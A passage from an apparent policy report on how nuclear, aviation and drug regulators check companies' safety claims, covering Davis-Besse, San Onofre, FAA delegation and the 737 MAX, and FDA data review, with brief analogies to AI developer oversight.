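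A week later the NRC asked FirstEnergy whether it could make the order unnecessary. The next day the company offered to run the reactor seven degrees cooler, name an operator to start emergency cooling, and shut down by 16 February. One NRC official called the measures "window dressing", because such a small drop in temperature would barely slow a crack in seven weeks. The NRC staff gave more weight to the operator. They learned only after agreeing to the delay that this person would also have other duties.

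The NRC had also made its own estimate of the risk. It put the chance of a nozzle failure that drained cooling water at one in 50 a year, and the chance that such a failure would damage the core at one in 370, a figure that came from FirstEnergy. Multiplying the two gives an added risk of core damage of about one in 18,500 a year. Under the guidance the staff were using, the NRC would generally refuse a change that added more than one in 100,000. Officials replied that the extra risk would last only seven weeks, but GAO found that even the seven-week total was about ten times the limit in related NRC guidance. The staff did not calculate how uncertain their result was.

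After the plant shut down, workers cleared about 900 pounds of boric acid from the lid. On 7 March 2002 they found a pineapple-sized hole in the lid, where leaking coolant had eaten through six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-sixteenths of an inch thick still held back the water, and the lining was bulging and showed signs of cracking. The NRC later roughly estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

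Richard Meserve, then the NRC's chairman, pointed out that the nozzle cracks fell within the range the staff had predicted. But the staff had asked only whether a nozzle would break off, and had not considered corrosion from boric acid. The NRC had known since at least 1979 that boric acid could corrode reactor parts, and two plants had found serious corrosion on their reactor lids in 1987. The staff apparently assumed that leaking coolant would flash into steam and leave harmless dry crystals.

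There were signs at the plant that it had not. Between late 1998 and May 2001 FirstEnergy had to clean acid off the building's air coolers 28 times, and rust and acid kept clogging the filters on its radiation monitors. A company official said he had shown an NRC inspector photographs of rust on the lid in 2000. The inspector didn't remember them, and said he would not have thought them important. The NRC inspected the plant less because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer. What the NRC's inspectors at the plant knew never reached a specialist who might have understood it.

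### The Inspector General and the penalties

In December 2002 the NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency from within, found that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The staff also seemed to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, and had let themselves be drawn into defending 31 December as a deadline. The head of the reactor office told investigators that he had never meant to issue the order because he lacked a legal basis for it, although the agency's lawyers had agreed to it. The staff had not fully understood FirstEnergy's safety measures or recorded why they accepted them.

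The Commission accepted only the last of these findings, and only in part. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Meserve (2003) replied that the experts had all agreed there was no significant safety concern, and that the August request had always allowed companies to justify a later date. He said that judging the decision by corrosion nobody at the NRC knew about at the time was "Monday-morning quarterbacking".

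He had a point about hindsight, but it doesn't excuse the missing records. GAO found nothing in the files to support or refute the charge about money, and the NRC did not send FirstEnergy a written assessment until a year after the decision. GAO also found that some NRC staff had worried about letting the plant run, though none had told managers that a nozzle was likely to break off.

FirstEnergy had also misled the reviewers. It recorded that workers had cleaned and inspected the whole lid in 2000, which they hadn't, and it gave the NRC inaccurate information in two answers to the 2001 request. The NRC said in *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005) that it would have closed the plant immediately if it had known of the leak. The fine was the largest it had ever proposed. But $5 million of it was for running the plant with a leak, and the NRC's *Notice of Violation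 and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005) assigned only $120,000, the legal maximum for one violation, to the inaccurate answers.

The criminal case cost the company more. In January 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to defer prosecution, and admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million*. Prosecutors also charged two employees and a contractor, and the NRC barred an engineer from the industry for five years. The two-year shutdown cost about $640 million, far more than all the penalties. The fines mattered less than the chance of discovery, which had looked small for years, because a company that expected to be found out would have inspected the lid.

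The NRC objected that GAO had not acknowledged how heavily the agency must rely on companies for complete and accurate information. All regulators rely on companies this way, but the NRC could use the coolers, the filters and perhaps the photographs to check FirstEnergy's account.

### San Onofre and changes without prior review

At San Onofre in California, the NRC never reviewed the faulty calculation before the equipment went into service. A rule called 10 CFR 50.59 lets the owner of a licensed reactor change the plant described in its safety analysis report without the NRC's prior approval. The owner needs approval if the change alters the plant's technical specifications, which are the operating limits attached to its licence, or if it meets any of eight criteria. These include making an accident more than minimally more likely, making a new type of accident possible, and replacing a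 method of analysis that the report describes. The company applies the criteria itself, keeps a written evaluation and periodically sends the NRC a summary. Inspectors check a sample. Some rule of this kind is unavoidable, because plants make far too many changes for the NRC to approve each one.

In 2010 and 2011 Southern California Edison replaced the plant's steam generators with new ones from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. Each had several hundred more tubes than the one it replaced and lacked the old design's central support column. Edison asked the NRC to approve some related changes to the technical specifications but decided that the new design itself didn't need prior approval.

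Tube vibration was a familiar hazard, and Mitsubishi had analysed it. But the real speeds of steam and water past the tubes were three to four times higher than its computer model had predicted, and every later vibration calculation used the wrong speeds. In the worst places the steam was also too dry to damp vibration well, and neighbouring tubes shook until they rubbed against each other. On 31 January 2012, less than a year after one reactor restarted with its new generators, a tube leaked and the operators shut the reactor down. Eight of its tubes later failed pressure tests. The leak released very little radioactivity, but neither reactor ran again, and Edison closed the plant for good in June 2013.

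An NRC inspection team decided in 2012 that Edison had followed the rule for the main design changes. But two years later, the Inspector General said the agency had missed a chance to question the company's evaluation during a 2009 inspection. Both findings could be right, since a company can follow a procedure correctly and still rely on a bad number.

The rule may also have influenced the design. Mitsubishi's own investigation found that its engineers had known the steam would be unusually dry and had considered changes to correct this. They rejected each one, partly because a design that differed more from the old generators might have been harder to justify under 50.59. Edison and Mitsubishi denied knowingly installing defective equipment. Even so, a rule that requires review only for changes that look large gives engineers a reason to understate them. AI developers could face the same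 temptation if they decided for themselves which model updates needed a new threat model.

### Why the NRC caught some errors and missed others

Oklo and FirstEnergy both failed to give the NRC the evidence it had asked for. Oklo did not get its licence, while FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse reactor kept running. An applicant has to prove its case before it may start operating, but the NRC has to justify an order to shut down a working plant. GAO observed that the NRC's staff wanted proof of a leak at Davis-Besse, which they could get only by shutting the reactor down. Meserve denied that the agency required absolute proof. Yet by 2004 the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down in its 28-year history. It did so in 1987, after finding control room staff asleep. A regulator's doubts therefore have the most effect before a product is in use. After that, the regulator needs a rule, written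 in advance, for how much doubt justifies halting the product's use.

The questions reviewers asked also mattered. Members of the advisory committee asked what would happen to the boron in NuScale's reactor after the emergency cooling had worked, which meant following the accident past the point where the applicant's analysis seemed finished. The staff at Davis-Besse asked a narrower question, whether the plant could run until a certain date before being inspected for cracked nozzles. They answered it fairly well, but it didn't cover the acid that was dissolving the reactor's lid at the time.

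It is harder to say whether an ordinary review would have caught the error at San Onofre. After the leak, NRC specialists found the discrepancy by comparing Mitsubishi's flow speeds with results from a different computer program, so the NRC had a way to catch it. But the staff run such checks selectively, and Edison had presented the generators as replacements for equipment the NRC already knew, so they might well have accepted Mitsubishi's numbers. Requiring an independent calculation whenever a plant replaces a major component would have been more likely to catch the error, because the check would not have depended on anyone being suspicious.

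## How does the FAA let manufacturers approve parts of their own aircraft?

The FAA delegates many of its approval findings to aircraft manufacturers' employees. This brings manufacturers closer to granting their own approvals than Southern California Edison, which could decide for itself whether its new steam generators needed the NRC's approval but couldn't grant it.

### From application to certificate

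A type certificate covers only an aircraft's design, and separate certificates cover the factory and each aircraft built there. After a manufacturer applies for a type certificate, the FAA sets the certification basis, which is the list of rules the design must meet. For a large airliner, most of these rules come from part 25 of the federal aviation regulations.

The manufacturer then writes certification plans, typically one for each system or group of systems. Each plan lists the rules that apply, the tests or analyses that will show compliance, and who will judge the results. This person may be an FAA engineer or a company employee with delegated powers. Once all the findings have been made and the flight tests are complete, the FAA issues the certificate.

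The FAA's power to delegate has existed in roughly its present form since the Federal Aviation Act of 1958. Under the U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates*, the head of the FAA may delegate to "a qualified private person" the examination, testing and inspection needed for a certificate, as well as the issuing of the certificate itself. The FAA can withdraw a delegation at any time for any reason it considers appropriate. It can also reopen a delegate's decision without waiting for a complaint, and must change or reverse the decision if it proves unreasonable or unwarranted. The agency therefore gives up very little legal authority, although it can only reverse decisions that it knows about.

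### From appointed engineers to company units

Part 183 of the regulations describes the types of delegate. For decades, many were individuals. A designated engineering representative was often a senior engineer at the manufacturer with a speciality such as structures or engines. The FAA checked the engineer's experience and made the appointment itself. The company paid the representative's salary, but on certification questions the representative answered to an FAA engineer, and the two could talk directly.

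In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), and Boeing received one in 2009. Under an ODA, the FAA authorises the company, and the company follows an FAA-approved procedures manual to select the members of the unit that makes the findings. The FAA now judges whether the company chooses, trains and manages its engineers properly, rather than judging each engineer itself.

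Part 183 requires the company to give unit members enough authority and to keep conflicting duties and other interference from affecting their work. So the FAA foresaw that managers might pressure unit members, but it relies on the company's managers to prevent this.

Supervising one organisation takes less of the FAA's time than supervising hundreds of people, but it can put more steps between a company engineer who has a doubt and an FAA specialist who might share it. The FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), takes no position on whether the ODA was a good idea in general, but recommends a review of whether the process had become so bureaucratic that it stifled necessary communication.

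### Who decides what

The FAA keeps the decisions that resemble lawmaking. It sets the certification basis, writes special conditions for novel features, grants exemptions and issues the type certificate for a new airliner. It also tends to keep findings that involve a new technology or an untried way of showing compliance. It delegates routine findings to the company. For example, if a unit member uses a method the FAA has accepted many times to check whether a bracket is strong enough, an FAA engineer would add little by repeating the calculation.

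Many findings fall between these extremes. In those cases, FAA engineers consider how dangerous a failure would be, how new the design is, and how well the company's unit has handled similar work. They also have to consider how many staff they have, although this is unrelated to the risk.

The division of work can change during a project. The FAA may keep a finding at first and delegate it once the design looks settled, or take it back if the company's work is poor. In practice, the FAA faces more pressure to delegate than to take work back. An office short of engineers gains time by delegating, and in October 2018 Congress told the FAA to fully delegate every function in a company's approved manual unless an inspection or investigation showed that safety required a limit. If a company makes a simple system more powerful after the FAA has delegated its review, the reason for delegating may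 no longer hold, but the FAA won't know to reconsider unless somebody tells it.

### The system safety assessment

Some of the most important findings concern section 25.1309 of the regulations, which covers nearly all the equipment on board, including the coffee makers. The manufacturer must show in a system safety assessment that the worse the effect of a failure, the rarer it is.

It starts early in the design with a list of functions, such as showing the pilots how fast they are flying. For each function, engineers ask how it could fail. One display might go blank, or all of them might. One might show a wrong speed, or all might show the same wrong speed, which is especially dangerous because nothing on the displays prompts the pilots to doubt it. The engineers work out what each failure would do to the aircraft, its crew and its passengers, allowing for bad weather and the phase of flight,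 and assign it a severity category. The category sets how rare the failure must be and how much analysis the FAA expects:

| Severity category | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Usual analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | No calculation required | An appraisal of the design and installation |
| Major | Significantly more work or smaller safety margins, perhaps injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | Often a comparison with similar equipment and its service record |
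| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the pilots | About 1 in 10 million | A detailed analysis, usually with calculated probabilities |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion, and never from a single failure | The same, with evidence that the failures involved are independent |

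If 1,000 aircraft of one type each flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would fly three million hours a year. A major failure exactly at its limit would then happen 30 times a year across the fleet, a hazardous one about once every three years, and a catastrophic one about once every 330 years.

The one-in-a-billion limit comes from Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, so they wanted Concorde's systems to cause no more than one such accident in ten million hours. Adding up every possible cause was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion flight hours.

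The limit therefore applies to each condition separately. If each aircraft in the invented fleet had 100 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, the fleet would suffer a catastrophe about once every three years. The FAA says the figures are not targets for the accident rate, and that it has kept them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. It also won't accept a low calculated probability on its own if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

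### One sensor or two

Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours. One sensor is enough if its failure would have a major effect, but it fails 100 times too often if the effect would be hazardous. If the effect would be catastrophic, one sensor is not enough, however rarely it fails.

With two independent sensors, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 100,000 multiplied by one in 100,000, or one in 10 billion. That is a tenth of the strictest limit. But the calculation only applies if either sensor can do the job alone. If the two disagree, the computer may be unable to determine which one is right. The designers may then have to let it switch the function off, or add a third sensor so that it can use the reading two sensors agree on.

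The calculation also assumes that both sensors were working at the start of the hour. Suppose instead that the second is a backup, and nobody would notice that it had failed until mechanics tested it every 1,000 hours. Just before a test, the chance that it has already failed is about one in 100. The main sensor has a one-in-100,000 chance of failing in the next hour, so the chance of losing both is about one in 10 million, a thousand times higher than before. To bring that down to one in a billion, mechanics would have to test the backup every ten hours. The FAA prefers equipment that detects such hidden, or "latent", failures automatically.

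Latent, or hidden, failures were a main reason the FAA revised its rules in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect on 26 September 2024. The agency conceded that its previous rules did not stop it from certifying an aircraft in which a latent failure combined with one other failure could cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must now eliminate dangerous latent failures where practical, and otherwise minimize how long they stay hidden.

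The strictest provisions cover catastrophes that need only two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that extra protection is impractical, that the hidden failures have a combined probability of no more than one in 1,000, and that once one has occurred, the chance of a second failure causing the catastrophe is about one in 100,000 per hour or less. An aircraft that only just met both limits would have a one in 100 million chance of catastrophe per hour, so it must do better on at least one of them to meet the one-in-a-billion limit as well.

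The revision also added the hazardous category and the ban on catastrophic single failures to section 25.1309. An advisory group had recommended the consistent approach to latent failures in 2010, and European regulators had adopted it in January 2020. The FAA had proposed going further by applying the one-in-1,000 limit to nearly all dangerous latent failures. Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics, objected that this could be burdensome for latent failures that are dangerous only in combination with several others, and several foreign regulators wanted the rule to match Europe's. The FAA moved that limit into its guidance as one acceptable way to comply.

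### What the probabilities leave out

Software doesn't wear out the way a sensor does, and a mistake in the code is there from the first flight. Engineers also can't test every possible state of a complex system. The FAA therefore accepts a disciplined development process as evidence, and the severity category determines how strict that process must be.

The FAA does not think it feasible to calculate the probability that a crew will make a mistake. If pilots can be expected to recognise a failure, and responding to it wouldn't overload them, the manufacturer may assume that they will respond correctly. It should check this assumption with pilots and human-factors specialists, and in complicated cases it may need a simulator or flight test.

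This assumption can also change the severity category. A failure that would crash the aircraft if the pilots did nothing may be classed as only "major" if they can correct it within a few seconds, as Boeing assumed they could for the flight-control system involved in the 737 MAX crashes. Under the 2024 guidance, manufacturers should also consider what happens if the pilots respond late or not at all.

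The manufacturer proposes the category, which affects the design, the evidence required and who reviews it. If the manufacturer rates the failure of a sensor as major, it may be able to fit one sensor, point to the record of similar equipment and write a short analysis. A catastrophic rating would require at least two sensors, evidence of independence, calculated probabilities and the strictest software process. The FAA would also be more likely to keep the finding for its own engineers. A higher category takes more time and money, so the company has an incentive to propose a lower one.

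The FAA can reject a rating, and it encourages manufacturers to discuss ratings early. But a reviewer who accepts a mistaken rating of "major" will later receive an analysis that meets every requirement for a major failure. To find the error, the reviewer has to question the account of what the failure would do before looking at how often it would happen. An AI developer has similar control over which safeguards apply if they depend on whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability and the developer decides that for itself.

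### Old rules for changed aircraft

Manufacturers often modify an aircraft that the FAA has already certified instead of designing a new one. The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

Section 21.101 of the regulations, known as the changed product rule, determines which standards apply when a manufacturer changes an aircraft. Changed parts, and parts affected by the change, should normally meet the rules in force on the date of the application. Unaffected parts can stay under the older rules. A changed part may also qualify for an older rule if the change is not "significant", or if meeting the newest version would add little to safety or be impractical. A change is significant if, for example, the assumptions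 behind the original certification no longer hold.

The 737 MAX therefore had to meet a mixture of rules dating from 1967 to 2012, the year Boeing applied. The safety assessment can carry over too. The FAA expects the manufacturer to consider how any modification affects the existing assessment, but the manufacturer may then simply state that the old one still applies.

There are good reasons for such a rule. Decades of safe flight are evidence that no new design can offer. And manufacturers might not improve an old model if each change meant certifying the whole aircraft again.

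The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the process worked for individual changes but did not deal adequately with their cumulative effects, interactions between systems, or the people flying the aircraft. It recommended evaluating how each change affects the whole aircraft and its pilots and mechanics. It also recommended criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support the safety improvements in newer rules.

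### The case for delegation

A new airliner needs thousands of findings, in subjects from metal fatigue to lightning. The manufacturer already employs specialists in all of them, while the FAA would struggle to recruit as many and keep them busy between projects. In the years of the 737 MAX, Boeing's ODA unit had roughly 1,500 members and the FAA office supervising it had about 45. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told a Senate committee in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do the delegated work itself. Company engineers can also spot a problem while the design is still easy to change.

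The safety record gives delegation some support. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review's chairman, Christopher Hart, put the five-year worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. US airlines had had one passenger death in more than ten years. The FAA delegated heavily throughout that time, so delegation is compatible with very safe flying. But engines, training and accident investigation also improved in those years, and the figures can't separate the effects of these improvements from those of delegation. A report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the 737 MAX crashes partly on "regulatory capture", meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it was supposed to oversee.

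The case for delegation is strongest for findings like the one about the bracket, where the method is settled and another engineer could easily check the answer. It is weaker for severity categories, because the company gains most from a favourable answer there and its engineers have no special knowledge of how an ordinary airline crew will react to a surprise. The FAA could also keep this work in-house with relatively few staff, since reading a list of proposed categories and challenging the doubtful ones takes far fewer people than checking all the analyses that follow.

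## Can delegation be made safe?

After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the Joint Authorities Technical Review didn't tell the FAA to stop delegating. Its members wrote that with adequate FAA engagement and oversight, the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise ...". Most other aviation authorities delegate too. The panel's chairman, Christopher Hart, told Reuters that the American system was "not broken" but could be better, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*.

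The panel thought the FAA had not been involved enough. The agency knew too little about MCAS, the automatic system that pushed the aircraft's nose down in both crashes, to judge for itself whether Boeing was checking it properly. The panel wanted the FAA to have enough experienced specialists that it never had to delegate work for lack of staff. It also wanted Boeing's unit members to be able to talk to FAA engineers without fear of punishment or of breaking a procedure.

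This argument depends on regulators staying engaged, but delegation tends to make them less engaged. An FAA engineer who no longer assesses flight-control software gets out of practice and may eventually not know what to ask. Once a company does most of the work, politicians have less reason to pay for government engineers who could also do it. And a company engineer's wrong finding looks just like a right one until something breaks, so after years without an accident the FAA may decide to check less often.

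The 737 MAX fits the view that delegation erodes a regulator's expertise, but doesn't prove it. The FAA had delegated a high percentage of the findings, and some of its own engineers had little experience of key parts of the design. But the shortage of experience may have come first and led the FAA to delegate. Decades of safe flying before the crashes also suggest that delegation doesn't always end this way.

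Doing the work itself does not guarantee the FAA's independence either. While deciding whether the 737 MAX could fly again, the FAA used a simulator to test how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" those tests. The FAA said the committee's report contained unsubstantiated allegations. If the committee was right, Boeing influenced tests that the FAA had not delegated, even though the system was under close scrutiny.

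### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress kept delegation when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Several of the Act's changes require the FAA to examine particular items, so the agency's involvement depends less on how busy its engineers are.

Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system on an airliner that can change the flight path without a command from the pilots, including how it can fail. They must also report later changes to the system, and the rule applies even if the FAA has delegated the findings on it. A company that knowingly breaks the rule faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the price of an airliner. According to its *Certification Reform Efforts* page, the FAA has since told manufacturers how to identify safety-critical information. The FAA also classifies a design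 change as a "major change" if it would appreciably affect an airliner's airworthiness. These rules should make it harder for a company to make a system more powerful after the FAA has stopped reviewing it.

The Act also limits what the FAA can delegate. According to Senator Cantwell's office, the agency must review and verify the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature, such as a flight-control system, before it can delegate certification work on that feature. If a manufacturer assumes that pilots will correct a failure within a few seconds, for example, the FAA must first satisfy itself that they will.

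The weak point is how the FAA decides that a feature is critical. The law covers features whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, and the manufacturer proposes those ratings. If the company rates a system too low because of an optimistic assumption about pilots, the system could miss the check meant to test that assumption.

Another provision, the U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members*, requires the FAA to approve anyone a manufacturer has chosen since January 2022 for the unit that makes the findings. This partly restores the older system, in which the FAA appointed each engineer. But the FAA can judge applicants only by their qualifications and record, which don't show how they will behave when a delivery is late.

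Congress made it illegal for supervisors at airliner manufacturers to harass or threaten unit members to influence their findings, or to give them duties that conflict with their work in the unit. It also required the FAA to assign its own specialists as advisers to members of large units, so that engineers with concerns know whom to contact.

### Pressure on Boeing's engineers

A February 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General came too early to test the Act, but it provides a baseline for judging later changes at Boeing. The auditors found that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure that unit members were "adequately independent" of the company, Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reported. They also doubted that the FAA's supervision would identify serious safety problems in future.

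Three years later, Boeing had made some progress. A panel of experts that Congress required in the 2020 Act reported on the company in February 2024, after reading more than 4,000 pages of company documents and interviewing more than 250 people. It found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its unit, which left fewer opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through a unit member's salary or place in the order for furloughs. The panel also found that senior managers and other employees saw the company's safety culture differently, and that many of those employees were confused by complicated procedures that kept changing.

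Salaries matter because a ban on threats doesn't stop a manager from giving a smaller raise to an engineer who raises objections. This kind of retaliation is hard to prove, since managers can nearly always find another reason. An AI developer that let its own staff approve its threat models would have the same problem, unless someone outside the product teams set those employees' pay.

In a more blatant case, the FAA proposed in September 2025 to fine Boeing $3.1 million for violations that included interfering with safety officials' independence, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). The FAA alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on schedule, although the member had decided that the plane didn't meet the standards. It is encouraging that the member objected and that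 the FAA found out, but the violations dated from 2023 and early 2024, about three years after Congress had outlawed this kind of pressure.

Whether the Act has improved hazard assessments is harder to tell, because manufacturers keep those documents confidential.

### The door plug and the airworthiness certificates

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. No one was seriously injured. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts had been missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair damaged rivets, and nobody had recorded the job or put the bolts back.

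This was a production fault, so it isn't evidence that Boeing's engineers misjudged a hazard or that its unit members approved a bad design. But a hazard analysis covers the aircraft as designed, and its probabilities mean little if the factory leaves out required bolts.

The failure also shows that the FAA may gain little by taking back a delegated task. Since 2019 it had not let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, so the FAA itself had certified this aircraft as safe to fly. By the final inspection, the cabin lining covered the place where the bolts should have been.

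In October 2024 the Inspector General judged the FAA's oversight of 737 and 787 production "not effective", Flying reported. FAA inspectors did not have to review the checks that show whether a new manufacturing process produces parts that match the design, and the agency's records system couldn't show whether the same violation kept recurring. The FAA also had no set criteria for returning powers to Boeing. In August 2023 it had tried to return the power to issue certificates even though 737 inspections were finding more problems, and it based its case for the 787 on only three inspections, according to the View from the Wing blog post *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*.

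The FAA had better evidence for its next attempt at delegation. It renewed Boeing's ODA for three years in May 2025, and that September Boeing and the FAA began issuing certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. After eight months, the FAA (2026) announced that production quality findings had been comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates. Since 20 July 2026 the FAA has again allowed Boeing to issue all of them.

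Comparing company and government inspectors at the same factories is a sensible test, and the FAA could use it for other delegated work. But Boeing's inspectors presumably knew about the comparison and had reason to be careful. The test also covered only finished aircraft, so it doesn't show whether Boeing should approve its own designs. The FAA's more persuasive reason is that inspectors who don't have to issue certificates can spend more time watching assembly, where they might notice missing bolts.

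### The European alternative

In the European Union, a company that designs airliners needs a design organisation approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Its engineers act for the company, whereas American unit members act for the FAA. One engineer prepares the evidence that a part of the design meets the rules, a second engineer independent of that work checks and signs it, and the company declares compliance in its own name. EASA issues the type certificate, but the company can approve minor design changes itself.

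EASA chooses which parts of the evidence to examine based on how new and complex the design is, how serious a failure would be, and how well the company has performed before. The FAA considers much the same things when it decides what to delegate. Safety in both systems therefore depends on the agency choosing the right parts to examine.

The European arrangement makes responsibility clearer because the checking engineer plainly works for the company, while a Boeing unit member has to represent the government and still get along with Boeing's managers. But the American arrangement gives the unit member a legal duty to the FAA and, since 2020, some protection in carrying it out. In 2003, Congress allowed the FAA to move towards certifying whole design organisations. The FAA never used the power, and Congress repealed it in the 2020 Act to stop the agency from withdrawing further from certification.

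Accident records can't show which system is safer, because fatal crashes are rare and both the FAA and EASA approve American and European airliners. EASA relied largely on the FAA's work when it accepted the 737 MAX in 2017, and so, like the FAA, it missed the danger of MCAS. It reviewed the design itself before letting the aircraft fly again.

### Prosecuting Boeing

Both systems rely on the company to tell the truth, and the government can punish it for lying. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility. The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid $2.5 billion, mostly to compensate airlines, and improved its defences against fraud.

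The door plug failed two days before that agreement was due to expire, as the families' lawyer notes in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). In May 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper anti-fraud programme, and Boeing then agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of independent monitor.

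In May 2025 the department, under a new administration, stopped asking for a guilty plea. It promised not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested another $1.1 billion. That sum consisted of a $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for the victims' families and $455 million for compliance, safety and quality. Boeing would choose its own compliance consultant and have no independent monitor.

O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 because precedent did not let him refuse merely for disagreeing with the prosecutors. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (2025), he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". Prosecutors had said that a jury might acquit Boeing, as one had acquitted a company pilot. O'Connor called this worry "unserious" because Boeing's chief executive had signed a confession.

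Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 of the families supported the deal, while dozens asked an appeals court to reopen the case (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). The Fifth Circuit refused in March 2026. It held that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal, but noted that prosecutors could bring the charge again if Boeing broke the new agreement (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). The court declined to rehear the case in May (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

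The fines were small compared with what Boeing stood to gain. Each was $243.6 million, and prosecutors based the first on what Boeing had saved because 737 MAX pilots did not need simulator training. Together the fines come to twice that saving. A company that is fined twice what it gains from a lie will lose money on average only if it is more likely than not to be caught. In this case, prosecutors investigated because two aircraft had crashed.

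Compensation and the grounding of the fleet cost Boeing far more than the fines, but the prospect of such losses deters only people who expect an accident. The employees who misled the FAA may have thought that they were just saving airlines the expense of training, and that what they hid wasn't dangerous. A modest penalty for each undisclosed change might have deterred them more, but only if the FAA reviewed enough of the design to find one before an accident.

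## How does the FDA test a sponsor's data, and what do advisory committees add?

The NRC and the FAA mostly read a company's analysis and ask for the evidence behind it when they have doubts. The FDA gets much of that evidence at the start, including data on each patient. Under the same rules, the maker of the café's deep fryer would have to submit its notes on all 100 trials of the cut-out, and a reviewer could count the five times the cut-out stuck. When the FDA wants outside advice, it can also have a committee of experts question the sponsor in public.

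### From protocol to patient files

The FDA's work on a drug starts years before the sponsor asks for approval. To test a new drug in people, a sponsor must first send the agency its protocol, the written plan of the trial, and wait 30 days in case the FDA objects. The protocol sets out who may take part, what treatment they get and which result will count as success. Before the large trials that decide most approvals, sponsors usually discuss the design with the FDA and can ask for its written agreement.

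Naming a trial's main outcome in advance stops a company from choosing it after seeing the results. Suppose a company tests a useless drug on 20 unrelated outcomes and counts as a success any result that luck would produce one time in 20. On average, it will find one false success. If it has to name a single outcome beforehand, its chance of a false success is one in 20.

The eventual application contains reports on the trials and electronic data on each patient's treatment, test results and side effects. The FDA can also see the case report forms, on which trial doctors record what happened to each patient. Cohen (2010) reports in *Rosiglitazone*, an investigation for the medical journal BMJ, that the FDA's rules have required companies to turn over individual case reports since the 1950s. Sponsors now routinely file the forms for patients who died or dropped out because of side effects,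 and the FDA can ask for the rest.

An FDA statistician repeats the sponsor's main analysis from the patient data and then checks whether the result depends on the company's choices. Suppose a company counts heart attacks only while patients are taking their pills, and finds 20 among 1,000 patients on the new drug and 20 among 1,000 on the old one. If another 15 patients had heart attacks soon after stopping the new drug, and five did after stopping the old one, the totals would be 35 and 25. A summary that gave only the first count would be accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it that the later heart attacks were missing.

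FDA inspectors also visit some of the hospitals and clinics that ran the trial. They compare medical records there with the data the sponsor submitted, which can expose invented patients or unreported side effects. They can't visit every site, so they tend to choose those that enrolled many patients or had unusual results.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) works more from the top down. Bo Odlind, who led its first assessment of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, told Cohen that the agency starts with the company's summaries and asks for more data if it sees fit. This takes far less work, but the reviewer needs some reason to be suspicious before asking for more.

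### What the files showed about rosiglitazone

GlaxoSmithKline sold rosiglitazone as Avandia. European regulators approved it in 2000 on condition that the company run a long trial of its effects on the heart. That trial, RECORD, randomly assigned 4,447 patients to either rosiglitazone plus one older drug or two older drugs. It was open-label, meaning that doctors and patients knew which drugs each patient was taking.

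In 2007, before RECORD had finished, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials and estimated that rosiglitazone raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. They could do this because GlaxoSmithKline had posted its study reports online under a settlement with New York State over a different drug.

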